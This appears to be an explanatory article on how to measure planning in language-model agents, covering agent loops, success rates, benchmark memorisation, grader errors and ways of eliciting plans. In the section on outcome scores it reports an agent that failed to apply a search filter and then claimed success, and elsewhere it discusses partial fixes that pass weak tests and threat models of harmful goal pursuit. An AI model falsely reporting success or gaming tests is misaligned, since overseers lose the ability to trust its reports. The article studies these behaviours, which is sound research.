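# Measuring expressed planning in language-model agents

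## What expressed planning means in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. These agents repair software, book travel and fill in web forms, and most tests of them record only whether they completed the task. Expressed planning is the planning an observer can see, either in a plan the agent writes or in the order of its actions. Measuring it means scoring how the agent went about a task, separately from the outcome.

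### The agent loop

On its own, a language model only produces text. A surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, makes it an agent by passing text to the model and carrying out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command on the computer. The harness runs any requested tool, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again, until the model replies with a message to the user. The prompt therefore grows with each step, and one request can lead to hundreds of steps. Some harnesses do more. In the general loop described in *AI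 Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), the agent also consults a memory before each action, and a checking component can reject an action before it takes effect.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program crashes on 29 February and asks an agent to fix it. The agent opens the files that handle dates. It writes a small test that requests 29 February from the program, then runs it. The test fails, which confirms that it reproduces the crash. The agent then edits the code and reruns the test, which now passes.

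The loop doesn't force that order, since the model could have requested any of its tools at each step, but many harnesses recommend it. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, call the four steps navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. They note that several coding harnesses, including SWE-agent and OpenHands, put a similar sequence in the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before the user's request.

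### Plans, trajectories and success rates

In the everyday sense that Liu and colleagues use, a plan breaks a goal into an ordered series of steps. Classical planning, an older branch of AI, has a stricter definition, which *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) applies to language models. A task has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state s₀, a set of goal states G, and a rule γ(s, a) that gives the next state when action a is possible in state s. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T. It is executable if each action is possible in the state where it is taken, and valid if it is executable and ends in a state in G. "Rerun the test" can be a step in the calendar repair, but a plan that puts it before "write the test" is not executable.

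The strict definition lets a program check every step, but someone must first write down all the states and rules. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did this for 50 small tasks, but nobody has done it for an ordinary code repository, so people who study coding agents mostly use the looser sense. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats a plan as a set of actions rather than a single sequence, with arrows between actions that depend on each other. Two actions with no arrow between them can come in either order.

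A stated plan is one the agent writes down, before the task or during it. Codex has a tool for this, `update_plan`, and other agents write a list in their text. An instructed plan comes from the developer or the user, like the four steps in SWE-agent's system prompt. These terms are not standard. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses "declared plan" for a stated plan. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) uses "supplied plan" for an instructed plan and "default behavior" for what the agent does without one.

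The trajectory is the full record of one run: the agent's text, its actions and what the environment returned. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this record from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may finish by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

The task success rate is the share of runs whose final result passes the benchmark's check. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from the code-sharing site GitHub, a repair succeeds if it makes the benchmark's failing tests pass without breaking the ones that already worked. Any test the agent writes for itself does not affect the grade. Agents behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often repeat each task. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) gives an example with three tasks,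 each run five times. If the agent succeeds in two runs of one task and in no others, its success rate is 2/15, or 13.3%. This equals the share of tasks it solved at least once (one in three, or 33.3%) multiplied by its success rate on the task it solved (two in five, or 40%).

### Three things people call planning

The agent might plan in writing by making a four-line to-do list before the calendar repair. It might instead write no list but still read before it edits and test before it patches, so that the structure shows only in its actions. The model's internal computation may also prepare for later words or actions, whether or not the agent writes any of this down. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looks for this internal planning.

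Expressed planning covers an agent's writing and actions but not its internal computation. The term is not yet standard. Papers on the same subject use "plan quality", "plan adherence", "plan compliance" or just "planning", and some switch between meanings without explanation.

The senses are worth keeping apart because a written rationale need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues therefore compute all their measures from actions rather than from the model's explanations. Oota and colleagues do use the text, but they separate the plan an agent declares from the plan it carries out, because an agent can choose a suitable plan and then depart from it, or follow an unsuitable one exactly.

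Actions are also ambiguous evidence of planning. One agent may read, test, edit and retest because it learned that routine from thousands of bug repairs in training. Another may work out the same order from the details of the 29 February crash, and their trajectories could be identical. Liu and colleagues raise this concern about the coding agents they studied, which fall back on workflows from training when they have no plan to follow. An orderly trajectory is therefore good evidence of structured behavior but much weaker evidence of foresight.

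### Ability and tendency

An agent may be able to plan but seldom do it. Researchers who measure AI behavior call what a system can do its capability and what it tends to do its propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from this distinction.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to put a number on the gap. They asked models to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, with a measuring tool that gave noisy readings, and separately tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block. From the separate test they simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it used that skill in full. Goal-directedness is then

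(actual score − random score) / (full-skill score − random score).

If random choice gives towers of 15 cm, full use of the skill would give 18 cm and the model averages 16.5 cm, the model scores 0.5. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Those models date from early 2025 or before and have long since been replaced, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. In principle, the same method can still be used to compare how well an agent plans when someone asks for a plan with what it does when nobody asks.

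Harnesses often include instructions to plan. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces a system prompt that requires the agent to start any task of roughly three or more steps by writing a to-do list. If the agent begins its first turn without one, a reminder repeats the instruction. A list written under these conditions can show how well the agent plans, but its presence shows only that the agent followed an instruction.

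To see the tendency, an evaluator has to remove the instruction. Liu and colleagues did this with four models, using SWE-agent and the same bugs for each, and the models' behavior differed a good deal. Devstral-small, a small coding model, still went through all four repair steps in most runs. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from reading the code to patching it.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that more capability only helps, whereas a propensity can hurt by being too weak or too strong, and that each task has a band within which success is likely. Planning seems to follow this pattern. In *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3.3-70B played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, and searched a partly visible graph, with instructions to plan before every action, at fixed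 intervals or never. Intermediate frequencies worked best. However, nobody seems to have built a standard scale for the tendency to plan. The battery by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues covers 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power, but not planning.

### When leaving a plan is good planning

Replanning means changing the plan partway through a task. Suppose an agent investigating a crash has written down that it will test the date-reading code, repair it and retest. The test passes, showing that the code handles 29 February correctly, so the crash must come from somewhere else, perhaps from the code that draws the calendar page. Repairing the date-reading code as planned would then be pointless.

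Tewari sorts an agent's possible responses to a surprise into repairing the plan, replacing it and abandoning the goal. In his mathematical model, repair takes more effort when the surprise has undermined more of the plan, while making a new plan takes about the same effort whatever has happened. Repair is therefore the better choice until the damage passes a threshold, after which the agent should make a new plan. If even a new plan would take more effort than it is worth, the agent should give up or hand the problem to a person.

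How much of a plan an agent must recheck after a failure depends on how the plan's actions are linked. When one of n actions breaks at random, the agent must recheck 1 + R/n actions on average, where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. The calendar repair is a chain of four steps, so it has six such pairs and the average is 2.5. For four unrelated chores, the average would be 1. Any change to the plan can also disrupt people who approved the old one, or other agents working alongside, because they may be relying on it. Tewari checked these results numerically and not on running agents, so they describe what an ideal agent would do.

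Running agents sometimes keep a plan too long and sometimes abandon it too soon. Paglieri and colleagues expect an old plan to lose value as the situation changes, especially after a surprise, but they also warn that constant replanning makes an agent backtrack and swing between subgoals. Giving up at the right moment appears to be even harder. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included ten impossible tasks in their set, and their systems recognized the impossibility in under 10% of episodes. The models included the rather old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so newer ones may do better.

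This is a problem for any measure that rewards sticking to a plan. GPT-5 mini, one of the models Liu and colleagues tested, often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs and followed the instructed plan more closely on hard ones, which looks more like judgment than carelessness. Measures that compare an agent's plan with a human's have a similar weakness. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), web agents revised their plans once after exploring the site. The share of plain-language plans that perfectly matched human ones fell from 60.6% to 56.1%, yet the agents completed significantly more of their subgoals.

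One remedy is to score the agent against its latest plan. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) does this with an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. If replanning was necessary, the judge gives full marks for following the revised plan. Someone still has to decide whether replanning was necessary. This is clear when a test result contradicts the plan, but many changes of course have no such visible cause.

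### What a planning measure is for

In another hypothetical run of the calendar repair, the agent writes a sensible plan to find the date code, reproduce the crash, repair it and retest. Then it edits a file it has not yet opened. It writes a test that fails for an unrelated reason, goes back to read the code, undoes its first edit, finds the right line and changes it. The benchmark's tests pass. The stated plan was good, the actions were disorderly and the result was correct, and a fair evaluator would record all three. The disorder can't be excused as replanning, because the agent made its first edit before it had learned anything that could have given it a reason to change the plan. Disorderly runs can also fail. Liu and colleagues show a real run in which SWE-agent spent its first four steps trying to reproduce a bug before it had looked through the code, and its patch failed.

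The most immediate use of a planning measure is to find faults like these. A developer who sees only that a run failed cannot tell whether the agent chose a bad plan or strayed from a good one, and the two problems need different fixes. The agent in the calendar case also had a fault, even though it succeeded, because editing before reading may do serious damage in a larger program.

People also hope to use planning scores to predict how agents will do on tasks longer than those in the test. There is some reason to expect a link, since Oota and colleagues found that agents given a plan but not held to it followed its order less often as plans grew longer. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on held-out tasks, and that propensities and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. But they tested traits such as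 risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, so whether planning scores are similarly predictive still has to be tested.

The remaining use is to judge what an agent could pursue if its tools improved. An agent may fail at a long project today because its browser works poorly or it lacks access to a database. If its plans are sound and its actions follow them, it may need little more than better tools to succeed, and an evaluator who looked only at its low success rate would miss this. This matters for safety because threat models often involve a system that pursues a distant goal by harmful means, and Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for that. *PropensityBench* (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous tools, and found general capability largely unrelated to the tendency to misuse them. A high planning score might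 therefore suggest how far an agent could get with a harmful project, but an evaluator would need separate tests to learn whether it would start one.

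## What a task success rate leaves out

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and each solves 60. Someone then reads the trajectories and finds that Agent A planned in 85 of its runs and Agent B in only 15. Here "planned" means that the run met some agreed standard, such as reading the relevant code before editing it. Both success rates are 60%, so nobody could tell the agents apart from those alone. Each run belongs in one of four cells:

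| | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Planned** | The agent worked in a sensible order and finished the task | A broken tool, one bad action or an impossible goal defeated a sound approach |
| **Unplanned** | Memory, luck, repeated attempts or an easy task made up for the lack of a plan | The agent worked haphazardly and did not finish |

The totals for planning and success don't show how many planned runs succeeded. Agent A had only 15 unplanned runs, so at least 45 of its 60 successes came from planned ones. If 51 did, A succeeded in 60% of both its planned runs (51 of 85) and its unplanned runs (9 of 15), and planning had no visible connection with success. If all 60 did, A never succeeded without planning. If only 45 did, A succeeded in every unplanned run but in only 53% of planned ones, perhaps because it saved planning for the hard tasks. To find out, an evaluator has to record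 planning and outcome for the same runs.

### Success without a plan

In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,815 runs of the coding agent OpenHands, powered by eight models, on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks. For each task, they merged several successful runs into a branching map of routes that work. They then scored each run by how much of the map it covered and whether it moved in a sensible order from exploring to editing to testing. Of the 1,136 runs that passed, 10.7% scored so low that Sahoo and colleagues call them "Lucky Passes". The share ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

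In 42 of the 122 Lucky Passes, the agent kept trying until something worked. Even if each blind edit has only a 20% chance of passing, five independent attempts have a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). Retrying does little harm on a test machine, but it could do damage if each attempt sends an email or changes a customer's records. In another 41 cases, the agent fixed only part of the bug and the tests missed the rest.

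Some tasks need little planning. Epoch AI, a research group, describes SWE-bench Verified as mainly a test of simple bug fixes in a small set of well-known code repositories. If the bug report shows the faulty line, an agent may not need a plan.

### Success from memory

An agent may also succeed because its model saw the answer in training. The risk is especially high with SWE-bench Verified, because the code, bug reports and fixes are all public.

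Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the text of bug reports and asked which files each fix would change. The models saw no code and no list of files, so they should rarely have been able to name every file. Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 65% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with only 12.2% of bugs from five other popular Python projects. On two batches from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that regularly adds new tasks, it did so for 12% and 17%.

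Part of that gap may arise simply because naming every file is harder when a fix touches many of them. If one correct file is enough, the gap for Claude 3.5 shrinks but remains large, at 72.8% against 43% for the other projects and about 35% for SWE-rebench. When given a list of file names to choose from, Claude 3.5 did slightly better on one SWE-rebench batch than on SWE-bench Verified (87.2% against 83.6%). Finding the right file is also only the first step in a repair. The study is therefore good evidence that the models recognize these projects, but weaker evidence that they remember the fixes.

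OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more direct evidence and explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one, the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report did not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned the name in training, from the project's release history.

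These tests show that models remember things, but not how much remembering raises their success rates. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures this by disguising the repositories. Chen and colleagues reworded the bug reports, renamed files and functions, shuffled the order of definitions and rewrote code near the bug, without changing what the program did. Success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 11.2 percentage points for three models. A fourth model's rate fell by 14.4 points, but they tested that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage.

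Chen and colleagues tested whether the disguise simply made tasks harder by applying it to 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model's success rate stayed at 17.27%. That is only 19 solved tasks, so the test could have missed a small effect, but the disguise had lowered the same model's success rate by 11.2 points on the older benchmark.

The disguise also changed how the agents worked. Chen and colleagues broke down the extra actions of two models and found that more than 80% were exploration. On one bug in Django, a popular tool for building websites, an agent needed 37 actions with the familiar names and 217 with the disguised ones, and submitted the same fix both times. Memory can therefore inflate a planning score as well as a success rate, because anyone reading only the short run might have credited the agent with an efficient plan when it probably knew where to look from the familiar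 names.

### Failure despite a plan

Conversely, Sahoo and colleagues found that 54.9% of the 679 failed runs in their set stayed fairly close to routes that had worked for other runs. They suggest that in these cases the agent followed a reasonable strategy but made a local error. The exact share depends on their cutoff for closeness, which was 40 points out of 100.

Even an excellent planner fails an ordinary test when a tool it needs breaks and there is no substitute. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent Planning Benchmark* that a final result depends on the agent's tool calls, faults in the environment and recovery from errors as well as the quality of the plan. In 300 of their test cases, a tool the agent relies on returns an error but another tool could do the same job, so they can see whether the agent adapts.

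A single bad action can be just as damaging. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), however good its plan. Real agents may do worse, because most have limited ability to notice and undo an early error, according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on long, repetitive computer work and found that they could not keep going through the full set of items even when they did each subtask correctly in isolation.

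Sometimes an agent fails a task that no plan could have solved. Some benchmarks include unsolvable tasks on purpose, to see whether the agent will say so, but others contain them by accident. Flawed tasks were OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found that 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In one, the tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. An agent could plan well and repair the bug correctly but still fail unless it happened to choose that name. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in it are broken too.

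### Comparing what an agent does with what it could do

An agent may fail because it lacks a skill, or because it has the skill and doesn't use it. The goal-directedness measure of Everitt and colleagues is meant to distinguish these two causes. A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it makes full use of its skills. A score above 1 suggests that the researchers underestimated the skills.

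Predicting the full-skill score takes the most work. For the tallest-tower task, Everitt and colleagues simulated an agent that measures blocks with errors drawn from the model's own record of measuring single blocks, then stacks the two it believes are tallest. For example, if the blocks are really 9.0, 8.0 and 7.5 cm tall and the errors are −0.4, −0.6 and +0.3 cm, the simulated agent measures 8.6, 7.4 and 7.8 cm. It therefore stacks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 16.5 cm instead of 17. The predicted score is the average over 10,000 such simulations.

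The study used three other tasks. In one, the model divided blocks of known height into two towers, making the shorter one as tall as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted distracting text from Wikipedia. The last task combined everything, with the heights unknown at the start. Eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted the tasks with three, four and five blocks, 30 times for each setting.

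None of the eight models was clearly making full use of its skills on the tallest-tower task or the combined one, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Goal-directedness can differ widely from success. No model did the building task perfectly, but Claude and Gemini had very high goal-directedness because they did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4o built specified arrangements almost perfectly, but it did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement, so its goal-directedness was lower. Encouragement helped a little. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers taller, but not as tall as predicted.

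Everitt and colleagues interpret the gap as unwillingness to use a skill. It could also arise because combining skills is itself difficult. *Beyond the Leaderboard* gives examples of agents that get most individual steps right and still fail the whole task. Everitt and colleagues ruled out one version of this explanation, that the models struggle with long conversations. When they led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than on the undivided task. But the models also no longer had to decide what to do next, so poor planning could still explain part of the gap. The logs are evidence against this, because they show that the models nearly always had the right general approach.

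Nobody appears to have replicated these results. The nearest follow-up, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), compared one model's moves through small grid mazes with the shortest routes. The model picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. The paper did not adjust its scores for the model's skills, so they measure something different.

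Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, accept that Everitt and colleagues' method could help separate ability from effort, but they doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how the observer defines the goal. A model that measures each block once scores badly if the goal is to build the tallest possible tower. But if its training also taught it to finish quickly, it may be pursuing a mixture of goals rather well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say they measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

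### Partial credit

Pass/fail scoring is crude, and another way to improve on it is to give partial credit. AgentBoard, a 2024 benchmark by Ma and colleagues, did this with a progress rate, which measures how close the agent came to the goal. One such measure is the share of subgoals it reached. An agent that finds the right flight but fails to pay for it scores higher than one that never opens the airline's site. Newer benchmarks such as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer, also score individual subgoals.

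Progress rate is useful for comparing failed runs, but it still measures an outcome. One agent can complete three of four subgoals by chance while clicking around, while another spends half its steps reading and completes none before time runs out. A high progress rate may not even reflect the agent's own plan. In one experiment in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, researchers gave agents accurate subgoals written by people and counted how many the agents completed. This left the agents no high-level planning to do, so the researchers could measure execution alone.

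### Errors in the success label

Benchmarks often misjudge whether a run succeeded. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) had experts label 1,302 runs by web agents on five benchmarks, then compared these labels with the results of the benchmarks' fixed rules and of 12 LLM judges. The rules counted as successful only 55.9% of the runs that the experts had labeled successful. One rule, whose expected answer was "Acadia National Park", rejected a full sentence that named the park.

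The judges recognized more of the successes but were too generous. None had a precision above 70%, which means that at least three in ten of the runs they passed had really failed. One judge approved a run in which the user had asked the agent to buy a box of cereal and the agent had only put it in the cart. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic copies of websites, the three methods gave these success rates:

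| Model behind the agent | Experts | GPT-4o as judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The errors can reverse a ranking. The experts rated GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, but Qwen2.5-VL scored higher under both automatic methods. Two of the experts agreed on 89.3% of the runs that both labeled, so the expert labels contain some errors too.

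Judges have improved since then. In *OSWorld-Pro*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93.0 out of 100 for how closely its task scores matched the human labels, compared with 96.0 for people. This measure differs from precision, so the two studies do not show exactly how much judges have improved. The same judge was much weaker at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible (61.9, compared with 91.6 for people), so it may still penalize an agent for failing at an impossible subgoal.

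Fixed tests can also accept wrong solutions, at least in coding. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and reran 11,041 repairs from 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the repairs, all of which had passed the original tests. The top agent's success rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. Together with OpenAI's audit, this means that the benchmark accepts some wrong repairs and rejects some correct ones. Such errors also put runs in the wrong column of the four-way table, so they can distort any comparison between planning and success.

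### The case for outcome scores

Outcomes remain worth measuring, most obviously because users want results. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight wants a seat on the plane, and a good plan doesn't help if the booking fails. Sun and colleagues, who built a benchmark specifically for planning, still call end-to-end tests indispensable.

Task outcomes also provide some information about planning. *PSE* (2026) divided the work of tool-using agents into planning, choosing tools and carrying out the calls, then gave one part at a time to a weaker model. Changing the model that did the planning affected success most. An agent that plans very badly will probably have a low success rate on long tasks, even if nobody can tell from the rate alone that planning is the cause.

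An outcome is also harder to fake with words than a plan is. Lù and colleagues describe a run in which an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The LLM judge accepted the claim. A program that checked whether the filter was on would not have made that mistake. A judge that reads a stated plan can be misled in the same way, because a model can write a convincing plan without following it. Outcome tests have loopholes too, as the partial repairs in *AgentLens* show, but an agent must at least change something in its environment to exploit them.

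An outcome score gives credit for good approaches that the evaluator did not anticipate. In *AgentLens*, 15 of the 122 Lucky Passes were unusual but valid solutions. They passed the benchmark's tests but got low process scores, largely because they did not resemble the other successful runs.

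## Choosing tasks and getting plans into view

To compare planning with success, evaluators need tasks on which planning can make a difference and a way to see the plan. An easy task can hide poor planning, and asking the agent for a plan can change how it works.

### Tasks that give planning a chance to show

The most useful tasks have several steps that depend on one another. The calendar repair qualifies because the agent can't rerun a test it hasn't written or sensibly patch code it hasn't found. Four unrelated chores don't qualify because the agent can do them in any order. A question that needs only one lookup is even less useful, because there are no steps to order and a careful agent leaves the same trajectory as a careless one.

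Mistakes should also have consequences. If an agent can undo every action without penalty, trial and error may work as well as a plan. Suppose instead that the agent must correct a customer list and then email everyone on it. If it sends the emails first, it can't take them back. The evaluator can run this task in an isolated copy of the mail system, so that no real customer receives anything, and still count the early emails as a failure.

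The task should allow more than one good route. If only one order works, every successful run follows it, and the order is little evidence of what the agent would have chosen. Li and colleagues looked for points in customer-service tasks where an agent could usefully read either of two records first. On the retail tasks, with no plan to follow, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the record at the top of the list in 96.7% of runs. When the researchers reversed the list, the model never chose that same record first. It was apparently starting at the top of the list, not prioritizing that record, so evaluators should shuffle any list the agent will see.

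The evaluator should include a few impossible goals to see whether the agent notices before it wastes its budget or does damage. The evaluator should also check that the other goals can be reached, because OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Tasks with a familiar routine can give a misleading picture of planning even when they have many steps, because the agent may only be repeating what it learned in training. One possible fix is to change the task so that the usual routine fails. In the calendar repair, the tests might run on a compiled copy of the program, so that the agent has to rebuild it after each edit. If the agent reads the build instructions and adds this step, it has adapted its actions to the task, which is better evidence of planning than another orderly run through the usual routine.

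Task difficulty also matters, and a single run measures it poorly. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* graded 381 WebArena tasks by having five models attempt each one five times without a separate planner. The models solved 14 tasks in all 25 attempts, 209 in some, and 158 in none. After one attempt per model, 188 tasks had looked unsolvable. The grades also depend on the models. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all five attempts on 219 tasks, and the older GPT-4o mini did so on 268, so a new generation of models needs a new grading. For most purposes, the 209 tasks in the middle group are the most informative, because a plan can't improve on a perfect record and tasks that every model fails may be broken.

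### Four ways to obtain a plan

The least intrusive method is to read whatever the agent writes unprompted. This leaves the run unchanged and shows whether the agent tends to plan in writing, but many runs may contain no plan to score. The amount of text can also depend on the settings. Claude Fable 5.2 and several other recent Claude models can write a short note before a tool call about what they just found and will do next. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, they write fewer of these notes at higher effort settings and in long chains of tool calls. An evaluator who only counted notes might conclude that the agent planned least on the longest tasks.

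Another method is to ask for a plan before the first action. This gives every run a plan, which makes agents easier to compare, but an agent that hasn't yet looked at the code can only write a generic one. In ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores, Mehta and Datta (*Plans Fade Fast*, 2026) waited until the second call to the model, then asked the agent to "list each physical action you will take in order", using the places and objects it had already seen.

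The wording of the request shapes the plan. In *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, the prompt for numbered lists told models to leave out optional steps and any step that checks another. An evaluator who marked those plans down for not checking their results would be penalizing the models for following instructions.

Asking a model for its plan also changes its internal state. Mehta and Datta ran Llama-3.1-70B with the request and its plan in the history, then replayed the same actions and results without that exchange. They compared the model's internal activations just before each action using cosine distance, which is 0 when two patterns point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The distance was practically zero before the plan, 0.453 at the first action after it and 0.110 at the second. These figures reflect the whole exchange, including the extra length of the history, and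 don't measure how much the actions would have changed. In a small test of Qwen3-32B, the distance grew over time instead.

The third method is to require a plan in a fixed place, such as a to-do list or a field in every reply. A program can then extract each version and compare it with the last. However, this gives the agent another thing to keep track of. In one configuration of *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, the agent had to review its plan at every step. One agent, asked to cut a product's price by 10%, entered the right price but didn't save it, then kept cutting the price until it ran out of steps. Another treated "click the Go button" as done when it wasn't, and waited for directions that never came. The written plans make these errors easy to diagnose, but the researchers suspect that planning and acting in the same reply helped to cause them.

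Some providers let developers force a model to call a particular tool, which would guarantee a to-do list. Anthropic no longer allows this on its newest models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, so the evaluator has to ask for the list in the prompt or require a reply in a fixed format. Claude models that still accept a forced call start their reply with it, so they would write the plan without reasoning first.

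Finally, the agent can declare what type of plan it will use. In experiments by Oota and colleagues, it chose among predefined, sequential, hierarchical and search plans. The answers are easy to count, and a program can check whether a run matches the declared type. But a list of options may introduce approaches the agent would never have considered, and examples in the prompt can change its choice. A label also gives evaluators much less to score than a list of steps.

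For most purposes, the best way to obtain plans for scoring seems to be to ask the agent for a plan, using fixed wording, after it has taken a first look at the environment. A separate set of runs should omit the request.

### Running with and without the request

The evaluator should start runs with and without a request for a plan from the same state, and compare them on things observable in both, such as the order of actions, the number of steps and the result. Suppose an agent reads the relevant code before editing it in 50 of 100 runs when nobody asks for a plan, and in 80 of 100 when someone does. The 50% rate describes the agent's tendency, and asking for a plan raises the rate by 30 percentage points. Reporting only the 80% rate, which describes behavior on request, would overstate how often the agent reads the code first in ordinary use.

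Each version needs several runs. When Li and colleagues gave a model identical input twice, its first relevant choice differed in up to 18% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of task. Both versions also need the same limits on time, steps and text, as in the experiments by Oota and colleagues. Otherwise the agent that writes a plan may do better simply because its limits were looser.

A third set of runs can separate the effect of asking for a plan from the effect of interrupting the agent. In these runs, the evaluator asks for something of similar length that doesn't involve planning, such as a summary of what the agent has seen so far. If this changes the agent's behavior as much as the plan request does, the plan probably isn't responsible for the change. Mehta and Datta list filler text of matching length among the controls their own comparison still needs.

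They also show how a plan can leak into runs that are meant to have none. In a set of question-answering tasks, their program stored the plan and the next action in a single message, then copied that message into the version without a plan. They excluded those runs from their evidence. Separate runs avoid this problem but lose the advantage of an identical history.

### What the format of a plan changes

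*Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, published in May 2026, tested whether agents do better with some kinds of written plan than others. It used the 158 tasks that no model had solved. One model, the planner, received the goal and a screenshot of the first page and wrote a plan. A second model, the executor, had up to 30 actions to carry it out.

The researchers tried four plan formats: a list of subgoals in order, a checklist of conditions to meet in any order, pseudocode (an outline that looks like a computer program, with loops and "if" statements), and a paragraph describing the work. GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen 2.5-VL 72B and Gemini 2.5 Flash served as planner and executor in all nine combinations, with five runs per task.

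To analyze the results, the researchers split the success rate in two. Let T be the number of tasks, R the number of runs per task, A the number of tasks that the agent solved at least once, and S the number of successful runs. Then

S / (T × R) = (A / T) × (S / (A × R)).

The left side is the success rate. On the right, A/T is the achievement rate, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once, and S/(A × R) is its consistency on those tasks. In the earlier example of three tasks with five runs each, the agent solved one task twice, so its success rate was 33.3% × 40% = 13.3%. An agent that solved two of the tasks once each would have the same success rate, but with a higher achievement rate (66.7%) and lower consistency (20%).

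The table gives the results for four of the nine combinations. Each cell contains the achievement rate, consistency and success rate, in percent.

| Planner and executor | List | Checklist | Pseudocode | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini for both | 5.1 / 42 / 2.1 | 4.4 / 35 / 1.5 | 4.4 / 34 / 1.5 | 5.1 / 75 / 3.8 |
| Qwen for both | 2.5 / 85 / 2.1 | 5.1 / 75 / 3.8 | 3.2 / 80 / 2.6 | 3.8 / 63 / 2.4 |
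| Gemini for both | 5.7 / 53 / 3.0 | 7.6 / 58 / 4.4 | 8.2 / 43 / 3.5 | 7.6 / 73 / 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini plans, Gemini executes | 10.7 / 47 / 5.1 | 8.9 / 44 / 3.9 | 7.0 / 53 / 3.7 | 9.5 / 43 / 4.1 |

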